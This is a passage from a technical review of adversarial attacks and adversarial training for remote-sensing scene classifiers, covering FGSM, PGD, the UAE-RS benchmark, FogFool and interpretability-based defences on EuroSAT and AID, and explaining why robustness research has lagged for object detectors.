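# Adversarially robust scene classification in remote sensing and why it transfers poorly to object detection

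## Scene labels, object boxes and adversarial attacks

Remote sensing is the study of the Earth's surface through images from satellites, aircraft and drones. Neural networks now interpret many of these images, and two of their most common tasks are scene classification and object detection. Scene classification means assigning one label, such as airport or farmland, to a whole overhead image. Object detection means finding every object of given classes, such as aircraft, vehicles or ships, and returning a box, a class and a confidence score for each. An attacker can make networks for either task fail by computing a change to the pixel values that is usually too small for a person to notice. This change is called an adversarial perturbation, and a model is adversarially robust to the extent that it keeps giving correct answers despite it. Researchers have done a good deal of work on robust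 scene classifiers and much less on robust detectors, even though a detector normally contains most of a classifier.

### What goes in and what comes out

An overhead colour image of an airfield might measure 800 by 800 pixels and show a runway, a terminal and four parked airliners. A network receives it as an array of 800 × 800 × 3 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A scene classifier typically shrinks the array to a fixed size, extracts image features through many layers, averages those features over the whole picture and converts the average into one probability per class. With 30 classes, the output is 30 numbers that add up to one, and the largest should belong to "airport". The output does not include the location of the runway or the number of aircraft beside it.

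A detector takes the same array and outputs a list of objects. For this airfield, a perfect list has four entries, each with four numbers that define a box, the class "plane", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The detector's backbone, which extracts image features, turns the picture into a grid in which each cell summarises one region. The detection head then computes class scores and box corrections for many candidate boxes across the grid. One-stage detectors such as YOLO do this in a single pass, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick out regions likely to hold an object, then classify and refine them. The last step removes duplicates and candidates with low confidence. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual confidence cut-off at around 0.45. Because the list can be any length,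 a detector can miss an airliner or report one on empty tarmac. It can also put a box in the wrong place, and a classifier can make none of these errors.

### The datasets

Five public datasets carry most of what follows.

| Dataset | Labels | Images | Classes | Image size in pixels | Ground covered by one pixel | Labels for an airfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | scenes | 2,100 | 21 | 256 × 256 | 0.3 m | airplane, runway |
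| AID | scenes | 10,000 | 30 | 600 × 600 | about 0.5 to 8 m | airport |
| EuroSAT | scenes | 27,000 | 10 | 64 × 64 | 10 m at best | none |
| DOTA | objects | 2,806 | 15 | about 800 × 800 to 4,000 × 4,000 | varies | plane, helicopter |
| DIOR | objects | 23,463 | 20 | 800 × 800 | 0.5 to 30 m | airplane, airport |

UC Merced dates from 2010 and has 100 images per class, all cropped from aerial photographs of US regions. Each image covers a square about 78 metres a side, with room for an airliner and a little of the surrounding tarmac, so the scene label "airplane" comes close to naming an object. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *AID*, drew a larger and more varied collection from Google Earth, with 220 to 420 images per class, including 360 of airports. An AID image can span from 300 metres to nearly 5 kilometres. Helber, Bischke and colleagues (2017), in *EuroSAT*, cut patches from the images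 of Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites that record 13 spectral bands. EuroSAT's classes are broad types of land such as forest, river, highway and industrial buildings. Ordinary classifiers do very well on all three datasets. Helber and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer network) on 80% of each dataset, and it correctly labelled 96.4% of the remaining images in UC Merced, 94.4% in AID and 98.6% in EuroSAT.

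In *DOTA* (2017), Xia, Bai and colleagues describe a dataset in which experts in aerial image interpretation marked 188,282 objects with four-cornered outlines that can lie at any angle. Upright boxes around vehicles parked side by side at a slant would overlap too much for detectors to tell the vehicles apart. The average DOTA image holds 67 objects, against about 7 in MS COCO, the standard detection benchmark of everyday photographs, and 57% of the objects in DOTA are only 10 to 50 pixels high. DOTA labels planes but not airports, because an airport's borders are hard to define. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2021) introduced an enlarged version with 1,793,658 objects of 18 classes in 11,268 images, and *A comprehensive overview of deep learning models for object detection from videos/images* (2026) lists airport and helipad among the added classes. Another dataset, DIOR, labeled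 both planes and airports from the start. According to *Fast Fourier Convolution Based Remote Sensor Image Object Detection for Earth Observation* (2022), it holds 192,472 objects in upright boxes, or about 8 per image. In DIOR the example airfield would get five boxes, one for each airliner and one for the airport.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, give an example close to this one: AlexNet, an early image network, labels an overhead image "airplane", and after a perturbation labels it "runway" with high confidence. They describe the attacker's problem as a maximisation:

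$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the weights of the network and $\delta$ the perturbation, an array of the same shape as the image. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true label. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$. Attackers often measure that size with $p = \infty$, the largest change to any single value, so no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each red, green and blue value change by up to 8 steps. That is hard to see, but the attacker may change all 1.92 million values in the airfield image at once.

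The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. FGSM keeps only that direction and moves each value by the full $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

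$$\delta^{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(\delta^{i} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{i}, y))\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is usually smaller than $\epsilon$, and the projection $\mathrm{Proj}$ moves any value outside the budget or the valid pixel range to the nearest allowed value. PGD is normally the stronger attack because the gradient at the original image becomes unreliable once the image has changed. A model that resists FGSM may still fail badly under PGD, and Xu and colleagues note that the first study to train scene classifiers to resist attacks tested them only with FGSM.

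Both methods need the model's gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker has these gradients, along with the model's weights and architecture. An attacker without this access can use a transfer attack, which means training or downloading a substitute model, computing the perturbation on it and applying that perturbation to the real target. Transfer attacks are more realistic than white-box attacks but usually weaker. Surviving one is therefore weaker evidence of robustness, since the target may have held up only because the substitute was too different from it.

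Even white-box attacks can make a model look more robust than it is if they use too few steps or an unsuitable step size. AutoAttack was designed to prevent this. It combines four attacks that need no hand tuning (three use gradients and one only queries the model's outputs) and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. But its procedure is fixed, and some defences defeat fixed procedures without making the model more robust. For example, one defence in the review by Xu and colleagues puts a denoising network in front of the classifier. The denoiser may remove a perturbation that was computed on the classifier alone. An adaptive attack is a fairer test because it takes the denoiser into account, for instance by computing gradients through both networks. Without an adaptive attack, an evaluation can't establish whether the defence removes the model's weakness or only hides it.

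Attackers can also use a patch, a small region whose pixels may take any value. A patch is usually visible, but someone can print it and lay it on or beside an aircraft, which is not possible with a faint change to 1.92 million pixel values. A patch is limited by its area instead of by $\epsilon$, so robustness to one kind of attack implies little about robustness to the other.

### Adversarial training

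Adversarial training is the defence that most of the later experiments build on. The model trains on perturbed images, and the training procedure recomputes the perturbations against the current weights as they change. The usual way to write the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above, which is to find the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss on a given image. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over the distribution $D$ of images and labels, or in practice over the training set. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make that average small. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so each training step runs a few steps of PGD on a batch of images and then updates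 the weights using the perturbed images. With ten PGD steps, this takes about eleven times as much computation as normal training.

Training with this formula teaches the model to resist perturbations of the kind and size included in the maximum, but does not guarantee resistance to patches or larger perturbation budgets. The weights that minimise the worst-case loss generally differ from those that minimise the loss on clean images, so accuracy on clean images often falls. Xu and colleagues describe this drop as significant in remote sensing. The formula has the same structure for a detector, but $y$ becomes a list of boxes and classes, and $L$ becomes a sum of several terms.

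### Robust accuracy and average precision

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a particular attack and budget, and it means little unless both are stated. It is also an upper limit, since a better attack could only lower it. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of perturbed images that fool the model. If a paper counts only images that the model labeled correctly before the attack, robust accuracy is clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, so a clean accuracy of 90% and a success rate of 60% give a robust accuracy of 36%.

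Scoring a detector takes more steps, and the first is to decide whether each predicted box is correct. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If an airliner's true box is 40 by 40 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is also 10 pixels too low, the IoU drops to 0.39. Under AP50, the more lenient of the common scores, a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5, so the first prediction counts as a hit and the second as a false alarm.

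Average precision (AP) then combines hits, misses and false alarms. The scorer sorts all predicted boxes of one class by confidence and goes down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are hits, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

$$AP = \int_0^1 p_{\mathrm{interp}}(r)\,dr, \qquad p_{\mathrm{interp}}(r) = \max_{\tilde r \ge r} p(\tilde r)$$

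where $p(\tilde r)$ is the precision at recall $\tilde r$. The maximum smooths out the dips in the curve. Averaging over classes gives the mean AP, or mAP, and the stricter COCO score also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

On the airfield, suppose the detector returns five boxes which, from the most to the least confident, are a hit, a hit, a false alarm, a hit and a false alarm. It has found three of the four airliners, and the AP is 0.69. Now an attack adds one false alarm with a higher confidence than all the rest. The detector still finds the same three airliners in the same boxes, yet AP falls to 0.48. (Real evaluations pool the boxes of the whole test set before sorting them, so a confident false alarm in one image can push down the score for aircraft in another.)

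A classifier's result on the same airfield is either right or wrong, so robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack. AP is harder to interpret, because a value of 0.48 under attack does not mean that the attack failed on 48% of aircraft or images. Clean accuracies on the scene datasets are above 90%, while a detector's clean AP can be far lower, and some authors rescale it. For attacks on digital images, Mei and colleagues use the detector's own output on clean images as the reference, which sets its clean AP to 100%, so aircraft it would have missed anyway do not count as successes for the attacker. The difference between a robust accuracy of 50% and an AP of 30 therefore does not measure a loss of robustness. Comparing each figure with its own clean value is safer, though still rough.

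### Why robustness might carry over

Developers usually build a detector from a network already trained to classify images, most often the everyday photographs in ImageNet. They replace its last layer with a detection head and continue training on images with object boxes. Xia and colleagues describe this as an established approach for aerial images in the DOTA paper. A detector built from a robust classifier might therefore inherit some of its robustness.

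There is reason to expect a backbone from an adversarially trained classifier to make a detector more robust, but the training does not guarantee it. Write the classifier as $c(g(x))$ and the detector as $h(g(x))$, where $g$ is the shared backbone, $c$ the classifier's last layer and $h$ the detection head. If no allowed perturbation $\delta$ moves the features $g(x)$ very far, then $h$ receives nearly the same input with or without an attack, and its boxes should hardly change. However, adversarial training of the classifier only aims to keep the label $c(g(x+\delta))$ correct. The features may still shift substantially in directions that make no difference to $c$ but matter to $h$, especially since the classifier averages over the whole image and the head relies on the features at each location. Continued training on clean images with boxes can also undo part of what the backbone had learned,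 and experiments are needed to measure how much survives.

### A literature that leans towards classification

Such experiments are scarce for overhead images. The survey by Xu and colleagues, printed in June 2023, reviews defences in remote sensing: several forms of adversarial training, networks that use context from the whole image, denoisers, and methods for spotting perturbed images. Its review of defences mentions no object detector, and its outlook lists object detection and video tracking as tasks that attack research had not yet addressed.

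Mei and colleagues list 16 attacks on remote-sensing classifiers and 15 on detectors, and 7 of the detector attacks date from 2022 or earlier. The two groups differ more in kind than in number. Fourteen of the classifier attacks change pixel values across the image, whereas 12 of the detector attacks are patches and none of the other three is a standard pixel perturbation. Detector research lags mainly in defences, but the attacks also provide little evidence of how an aerial detector performs under pixel perturbations of up to 8/255.

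Robust scene classification has been studied more than robust object detection, but *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Huang and Hu, March 2026) still describes it as "an open challenge". The survey calls for progress in adversarial training, certified defences (which come with a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the label) and robustness evaluations suited to overhead images.

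## The UAE-RS benchmark of attacks on scene classifiers

The first attacks on classifiers of satellite photographs used patches. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, reasoned that nobody can subtly repaint several square kilometres of ground, so a physical attacker would have to change one small area. They simulated this digitally on 66 sites from Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite images showing the same places on different dates. They placed an opaque square, 30 to 50 metres wide and made of flat-coloured cells half a metre across, in the centre of the scene. They optimised the colours to make a classifier return a label of their choice, such as "hospital" or "crop field".

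Czaja and colleagues tested each patch on a sequence of at least eight images of the same site. The classifier gave the chosen label to 19.2% of images when they designed the 50-metre patch on the first image alone, and to 53.1% when they designed it on the first four. Part of that gain probably arises because the test included the images used to design the patch. The classifier gave some wrong label to 67.3% of the images, but a square of that size may cause errors just by hiding the middle of the scene. The attack succeeded less often on large scenes such as stadiums and shopping malls, where the patch covers fewer pixels once the image is shrunk to the classifier's input size.

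Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*, turned to faint changes across the whole image. They attacked ResNet-50 and an older network, InceptionV1, with FGSM and with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the FGSM step several times. BIM fooled ResNet-50 on 86.3% of the UC Merced images, but on only 14.3% of those from NWPU-RESISC45 (NWPU for short), a dataset of 31,500 images in 45 classes. It fooled InceptionV1 about 1% of the time or less. (The results table gives 11.11% for InceptionV1 on NWPU, but the 94 successes listed beside it are only 0.37% of the 25,200 images.)

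These low rates are poor evidence of robustness because Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network had more than 0.7 confidence in the right label before the attack and in the wrong label after it. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, counted any change from a correct label to a wrong one. In their tests, BIM fooled a ResNet-50 trained on NWPU every time.

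### Attack selectivity

Chen and colleagues also found that most wrong labels fall on a few classes, which they called attack selectivity. They reduced the features from the last layer of ResNet-50 to a few dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar images close together, and measured how far images of one class lay from the centres of the others. In their examples from UC Merced, most of the wrong labels came from the five nearest classes. Their explanation is that a small perturbation can move an image's features only a short way, so the image usually ends up in a neighbouring class.

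That account is plausible but incomplete. t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances between clusters, and the evidence is a handful of examples. Chen and colleagues also noticed that most of their adversarial images were labeled "beach", including an airplane, with 99.87% confidence. Resemblance doesn't obviously explain that. Zhuang and colleagues later saw both patterns on UC Merced. All their networks tended to mislabel chaparral (dry scrubland) as forest, which looks similar from above, but ResNet-50 also labeled many unrelated scenes "golf course" and DenseNet201 labeled many "river". The wrong label seems to depend partly on which scenes look alike and partly on the individual network. Robust accuracy doesn't capture this difference, since chaparral labeled as forest and an airplane labeled as a beach each count as one error.

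### How Mixup-Attack and Mixcut-Attack work

Czaja, Chen and their colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier. Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, studied transfer attacks instead and published the resulting images as a benchmark, UAE-RS. "Universal" here means that many networks misclassify the same altered image, though each image still gets its own perturbation.

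Ordinary perturbations often transfer poorly because they exploit details of the substitute model that other networks do not share. Image networks differ less in their early layers, where most extract similar edges and textures. Xu and Ghamisi therefore attack the features at the substitute's first pooling layer, which shrinks the feature grid.

The attack starts with a virtual image $\tilde{x}$ that combines ten training images, each from a different class. Mixup-Attack averages them pixel by pixel:

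$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \tfrac{1}{10}\, x_i$$

The result looks like ten faint scenes on top of one another. Mixcut-Attack instead cuts a horizontal strip one tenth of the height from each image and stacks the ten strips. Either way, the virtual image belongs to no single class, so the attack can push almost any input toward it and away from the correct class.

The attacker then changes the real image $x$ so that its early features resemble those of the virtual image. If $f(x)$ is the array of features at the first pooling layer, the loss is

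$$L_{mix} = -\sum f(x)\,\log\frac{f(x)}{f(\tilde{x})}$$

with the sum running over every position and channel. Without the minus sign, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Raising $L_{mix}$ therefore pulls the two sets of features together.

This loss takes no account of the label that the substitute predicts. To push the prediction away from the true label as well, Xu and Ghamisi add the usual cross-entropy loss with a small weight:

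$$L = L_{mix} + \beta L_{ce}$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.0005 for Mixup-Attack and 0.005 for Mixcut-Attack, after trying a range of values.

The attacker raises $L$ in five updates, each with a momentum term $g$ that starts at zero:

$$g_{t+1} = g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(x_t + \alpha\,\frac{g_{t+1}}{\|g_{t+1}\|_\infty}\right)$$

The first formula adds the newest gradient, scaled to a standard size, to the sum of the earlier ones. Directions that raise the loss at every step build up, while those that keep reversing cancel out. The second formula changes the pixel value with the largest accumulated gradient by the full step size $\alpha$ and the rest by proportionally less, whereas FGSM changes them all by the same amount.

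### A perturbation budget of 1

Xu and Ghamisi set both the budget $\epsilon$ and the step size $\alpha$ to 1 for every attack they compare, but they do not give the scale of the pixel values. The description on the project's code page, *UAE-RS* from the Institute of Advanced Research in Artificial Intelligence (IARAI), does not give it either.

The scale of the pixel values makes a large difference. If they run from 0 to 255, one step changes a value by at most 1/255 and five steps by at most 5/255, which is a stricter limit than the common 8/255. Many networks, however, take inputs standardised by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. With the constants commonly used for ImageNet models, a change of 1 on that scale is about 57/255. A scale from 0 to 1 is unlikely, because a budget of 1 would then be no limit. Xu and Ghamisi also don't describe projecting back to the budget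 after each update, so five steps of size 1 could exceed an $\epsilon$ of 1.

The budget therefore can't be converted to a fraction of 255, so success rates on UAE-RS are not directly comparable with results at 8/255 or 16/255. Anyone who downloads the benchmark could estimate the real size of the changes by subtracting the clean images from the altered ones. Comparisons between the attacks in the paper are safer because they share the same nominal settings, although FGSM takes one step and the iterative attacks take five.

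### Results on AID

For the AID experiments, Xu and Ghamisi trained each network on half of the dataset and attacked the other 5,000 images. The table shows the percentage of images that each network labeled wrongly, with ResNet18 as the attacker's substitute model. I-FGSM is another name for BIM.

| Network under attack | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | Mixup-Attack | Mixcut-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
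| AlexNet | 10.3 | 22.5 | 47.8 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| VGG16 | 10.0 | 28.7 | 71.2 | 75.6 | 86.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 7.0 | 38.6 | 56.4 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| ResNet101 | 7.1 | 29.4 | 69.0 | 92.1 | 90.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 4.5 | 31.7 | 75.9 | 84.9 | 89.8 |
| DenseNet201 | 3.7 | 24.2 | 71.6 | 81.6 | 90.4 |
| RegNetX-400MF | 5.6 | 24.2 | 56.1 | 76.3 | 80.8 |
| RegNetX-16GF | 4.2 | 22.7 | 60.5 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| ResNet18 (the substitute itself) | 5.2 | 82.2 | 99.98 | 94.5 | 99.98 |

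Mixcut-Attack fooled the eight unseen networks 76.5% to 90.4% of the time, compared with 22.5% to 38.6% for FGSM. These success rates include images that the network mislabels even without an attack, so robust accuracy here is 100% minus the success rate. AlexNet, for example, mislabels 10.3% of the clean images, so FGSM raised its error rate by only about 12 points.

Mixcut-Attack takes five steps, so the iterative I-FGSM is a closer comparison than the single-step FGSM. Averaged over the eight unseen networks, the success rate is 27.7% for FGSM, 63.6% for I-FGSM and 85.3% for Mixcut-Attack. I-FGSM, an ordinary iterative attack, therefore closes more than half of the gap between FGSM and Mixcut-Attack, but the remaining 22 points are still a large improvement.

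Not all of that improvement comes from the early features. Xu and Ghamisi added the parts of the attack one at a time, with Inception-v3 as the target. On AID, cross-entropy alone fooled it 56.4% of the time. The feature loss from Mixcut-Attack raised this to 61.3%, and momentum raised it to 76.5%. On UC Merced, most of the gain came from the feature loss from Mixup-Attack, which raised the rate from 31.7% to 64.6%, and momentum added another 6 points. Momentum comes from an earlier attack that the paper leaves out of its comparison, so it is unclear how far Mixcut-Attack would beat a standard momentum attack on AID.

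The attack's success rate also depends on the substitute network. Mixcut-Attack fooled the other eight networks 72.8% to 93.9% of the time when DenseNet121 replaced ResNet18 as the substitute, but only 56.6% to 81.3% of the time when RegNetX-400MF did.

Xu and Ghamisi also attacked semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel, and found Mixup-Attack stronger than Mixcut-Attack. On aerial images of the German town of Vaihingen, Mixup-Attack made one segmentation network mislabel 71.6% of pixels, against 44.3% for Mixcut-Attack. They suggest that Mixcut-Attack's strips from other scenes rearrange an image's content without changing its pixel values, which may disturb a single label for the whole image more than separate labels for each pixel. If they are right, the best attack on a scene classifier may not be the best attack on a model whose output depends on location,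 such as a detector, but UAE-RS contains no detection images to test this.

### What the stored images can test

To build the benchmark, Xu and Ghamisi saved the images that Mixcut-Attack generated using ResNet18, 5,000 from AID and 1,050 from UC Merced. IARAI also provides a script that measures a trained network's accuracy on them. This takes no more computation than an ordinary accuracy test because it doesn't require computing gradients or tuning an attack. Xu and Ghamisi tested 16 classifiers, which scored 88.3% to 96.3% on the clean AID images. On the attacked versions, ResNet18 scored 0.02% and the other 15 scored between 6.2% and 23.5%.

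UAE-RS tests every model on the same adversarial images, so a difference between two scores can't come from one researcher using a stronger attack than another. The images represent one realistic threat, an attacker who prepares them on an ordinary ResNet18 without knowing anything about the target model. This attacker has an advantage, though, because Xu and Ghamisi trained the ResNet18 on the same images as the targets. A new classifier must train on the training half of each dataset, or its training data will include clean versions of the test images.

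UAE-RS cannot measure a model's robustness to attacks aimed at that model. RegNetX-400MF, an undefended network, labels 19.2% of the stored AID images correctly. When Xu and Ghamisi attacked it directly using I-FGSM with the same nominal budget, it labeled only 0.04% correctly. The gap could be much wider for a defended model, because the stored images are not adapted to its defense. A developer could also train on the stored images, or on new ones made from the same ResNet18, and raise the score without making the model robust to other attacks. Adversarial training avoids this problem because its perturbations are not fixed. A low score on UAE-RS is therefore more informative than a high one, because a model that fails on the stored images is vulnerable even to an attacker who knows nothing about it.

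Scores also partly reflect how much a network resembles the substitute, ResNet18. Xu and Ghamisi conclude that deeper networks generally resist transfer attacks better, and this holds within some families. Accuracy on the stored AID images rises from 12.6% for VGG11 to 15.4% for VGG19. But AlexNet, the shallowest of the 16 networks, scores 18.3%, while ResNet-50 scores 6.2%. ResNet-50 is much deeper than AlexNet but shares its basic design with ResNet18, so similarity to the substitute may explain the ranking at least as well as depth.

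### Attacks through public pretrained models

The attacker in UAE-RS needs a classifier trained on overhead images. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* that an attacker can instead know only which public ImageNet model the developer started from. This attacker never sees the finished classifier, its list of classes or any overhead images.

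Bai and colleagues work with the public model's neurons, meaning the individual numbers in its final feature output. ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. They pick 12 whose values are strongly related and search for a perturbation that drives each one to ten standard deviations above its average on ImageNet photographs. They optimise the perturbation over 5,000 such photographs at once, within a limit of 16/255. The result is a single pattern that the attacker can add to any image, whereas Mixcut-Attack computes a new perturbation for each image.

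On AID, these patterns cut the accuracy of four fine-tuned classifiers by 80.0 percentage points on average. ResNet-50 fell from 90.4% to 6.8%, and VGG11, the most resistant of the four, from 89.8% to 16.1%. On UC Merced, accuracy fell by about 75 points on average.

These figures come from a setting that favours the attacker. Bai and colleagues froze most of each public model and retrained only its last layer or last three layers, so the finished classifier computed nearly the same features as the attacker's copy. Retraining the whole network might weaken the attack, but they did not test that. When the attacker's public model had a different architecture from the target, patterns from ResNet18 lowered accuracy on AID by 64.4 points on average, and patterns from VGG11 by 53.7. These drops are still severe, though the budget is twice the common 8/255. The experiments do not cover detectors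 built from the same public models.

### Perturbations shaped like fog

Zhuang and colleagues dropped the per-pixel budget altogether. Their attack, FogFool, covers the image with artificial fog and adjusts the fog until the classifier fails. The fog starts as Perlin noise, a standard technique in computer graphics for smooth, irregular textures such as clouds. They add six layers of it, from coarse to fine, to form a mask $C$, whiten the mask slightly and blend it with the image:

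$$F = 0.8\,C + 0.2, \qquad x_{adv} = 0.6\,F + 0.4\,x$$

The attacker then changes $C$ in 20 steps of 1/255 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), using momentum and the gradient of the classifier's loss. After each step, the attacker blurs the mask slightly so that it still looks like fog.

The thickest fog brightens a black pixel by 0.6, or 153 out of 255 intensity levels, far beyond any usual perturbation budget. Most of that change is plain fog. The 20 optimisation steps can shift the fog mask by at most 20/255, which blending reduces to just under 10/255 in the final image. Most of the networks kept over 90% of their clean accuracy under equally dense fog without optimisation, so the small optimised part causes most of the accuracy loss.

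FogFool's main result is that its fog also fools networks it was not computed on. Zhuang and colleagues computed the fog on three networks together and applied it to five others. On NWPU (without its "cloud" class, which the fog would imitate), it fooled the unseen networks 83.7% of the time on average, against 76.3% for the best of seven rival attacks. These rates exclude images that the networks misclassified before the attack. On UC Merced the lead was only one percentage point, at 51.6% against 50.6%. There, FogFool did far better than that rival on AlexNet but worse on ResNet101, DenseNet201 and EfficientNet-B0. The attacks also had no common limit on how much they could change an image, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the shape of the fog and how much from a larger total change.

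The fog also survives some simple clean-up methods better than ordinary perturbations do. When Zhuang and colleagues smoothed the attacked UC Merced images before classification, FogFool still fooled DenseNet121 68.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for AutoAttack. With JPEG compression and ResNet-50, the two were nearly level, at 30.1% and 28.1%. Smoothing removes fine pixel noise and leaves broad patterns mostly intact, so FogFool has a built-in advantage in the first comparison. Neither attack accounted for the clean-up step, and an adaptive version of AutoAttack might close much of the gap under smoothing.

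## Adversarially trained classifiers on EuroSAT and AID

Xu, Du and Zhang (2021), in *Assessing the Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks for Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, were the first to apply adversarial training to overhead scenes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Images*, describe two ways in which this recipe departs from the standard one. The network first trains on clean images alone. It then trains on clean and perturbed images together, with equal weight on the two losses:

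$$L_{total} = L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + L(\theta, x, y)$$

The adversarially trained networks resisted attack much better, but the test used only FGSM, which Xu and colleagues call "naive". FGSM overstates robustness because it tries only one perturbation per image, and the network may fail on others of the same size. A network trained on one-step perturbations can also learn to distort its loss around each image, so that the gradient no longer points towards a perturbation that causes an error. FGSM then fails, but an attack that takes a few smaller steps still finds one.

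Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in four ways on a hyperspectral image, which has about a hundred colour bands instead of three, and attacked each version with a budget of 8/255. The table shows the percentage of correct labels, which gives an idea of how large the difference can be.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 97.1 | 91.7 | 75.3 | 72.9 |
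| With clean pretraining | 88.0 | 49.6 | 37.0 | 30.6 |
| With the clean loss added | 97.2 | 75.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| With both (the 2021 recipe) | 86.8 | 40.6 | 28.8 | 25.2 |

Accuracy under FGSM is 15 to 19 points higher than under AutoAttack in every row. The 2021 recipe also does far worse than standard adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues think that both additions make the network too confident on clean images, at the expense of perturbed ones. That may be right, but clean pretraining also lowered clean accuracy by 9 points. This is strange and could mean that the training settings suited it badly. I would not use the last row to judge how the recipe does on ordinary scenes.

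### A small network and a 200-step attack

Tasneem and Islam (2024), in *Improve Adversarial Robustness of AI Models in Remote Sensing*, used a much stronger test, attacking their classifiers with 200 steps of white-box PGD at six budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. They used the colour version of EuroSAT at full size and shrank the AID images to 200 × 200 pixels to save computation. For both datasets, they trained on 70% of the images and tested on the rest.

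The network is small, with three convolutional layers, pooling over the whole image, and a final layer that gives the class scores. It has fewer than 170,000 weights, compared with more than 23 million in a ResNet-50. Each feature in the third layer depends on a square of 34 × 34 pixels, about 3% of the area of a downscaled AID image.

Tasneem and Islam compared ordinary training, adversarial training and four variants that also try to keep the explanation of the network's answer stable. For adversarial training they used ten PGD steps of 2/255 each. Their list of settings omits the training budget, which would help explain where the robustness fails.

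### Training for a stable explanation

The four variants come from Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*. The explanation is a class activation map, a heat map of the regions that count towards a given class. If $A_k(u,v)$ is the value of feature $k$ at position $(u,v)$ in the last convolutional layer, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that feature for class $c$, the map is

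$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_k^c\, A_k(u,v)$$

An attack that changes the label usually changes the maps too. The training therefore penalises the difference between the maps of a clean image $x$ and a perturbed image $x'$:

$$\tilde D(x,x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\|M_y(x)-M_y(x')\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\|M_i(x)-M_i(x')\|_1$$

The first term covers the true class $y$. The second covers the other classes, with more weight $p_i$ on those to which the network assigns higher probability. The full training loss is the usual classification loss plus $\gamma \tilde D$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

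This should help because, in a network that averages its last features over the image, the score of a class is the average of its map plus a constant. If the map barely changes, the score can't change much either. But the map can change without changing the score, for example by rising in one corner and falling in another. The penalty therefore favors features that stay stable at each location, not just a stable label. A detection head would benefit from that, though Tasneem and Islam tested only classifiers.

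The variants differ in how they choose the perturbed image:

- Int looks for the perturbation that changes the maps most.
- Int2 looks for the perturbation that raises the classification loss most, then penalises the change in the maps that it causes.
- Int-Adv and Int2-Adv do the same as Int and Int2 respectively, and add the ordinary adversarial training loss.

### Results on EuroSAT and AID

Tasneem and Islam report these percentages of correctly labeled test images for EuroSAT without data augmentation. Each row is one PGD budget, in units of 1/255.

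| Budget | Ordinary | Adversarial | Int | Int-Adv | Int2 | Int2-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 88.0 | 80.5 | 52.5 | 45.5 | 51.5 | 48.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 62.5 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.5 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 30.5 | 41.0 | 36.0 | 37.5 | 35.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 9.9 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 3.5 | 19.0 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 2.0 | 18.5 | 22.5 | 19.9 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 21.9 |

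And for AID:

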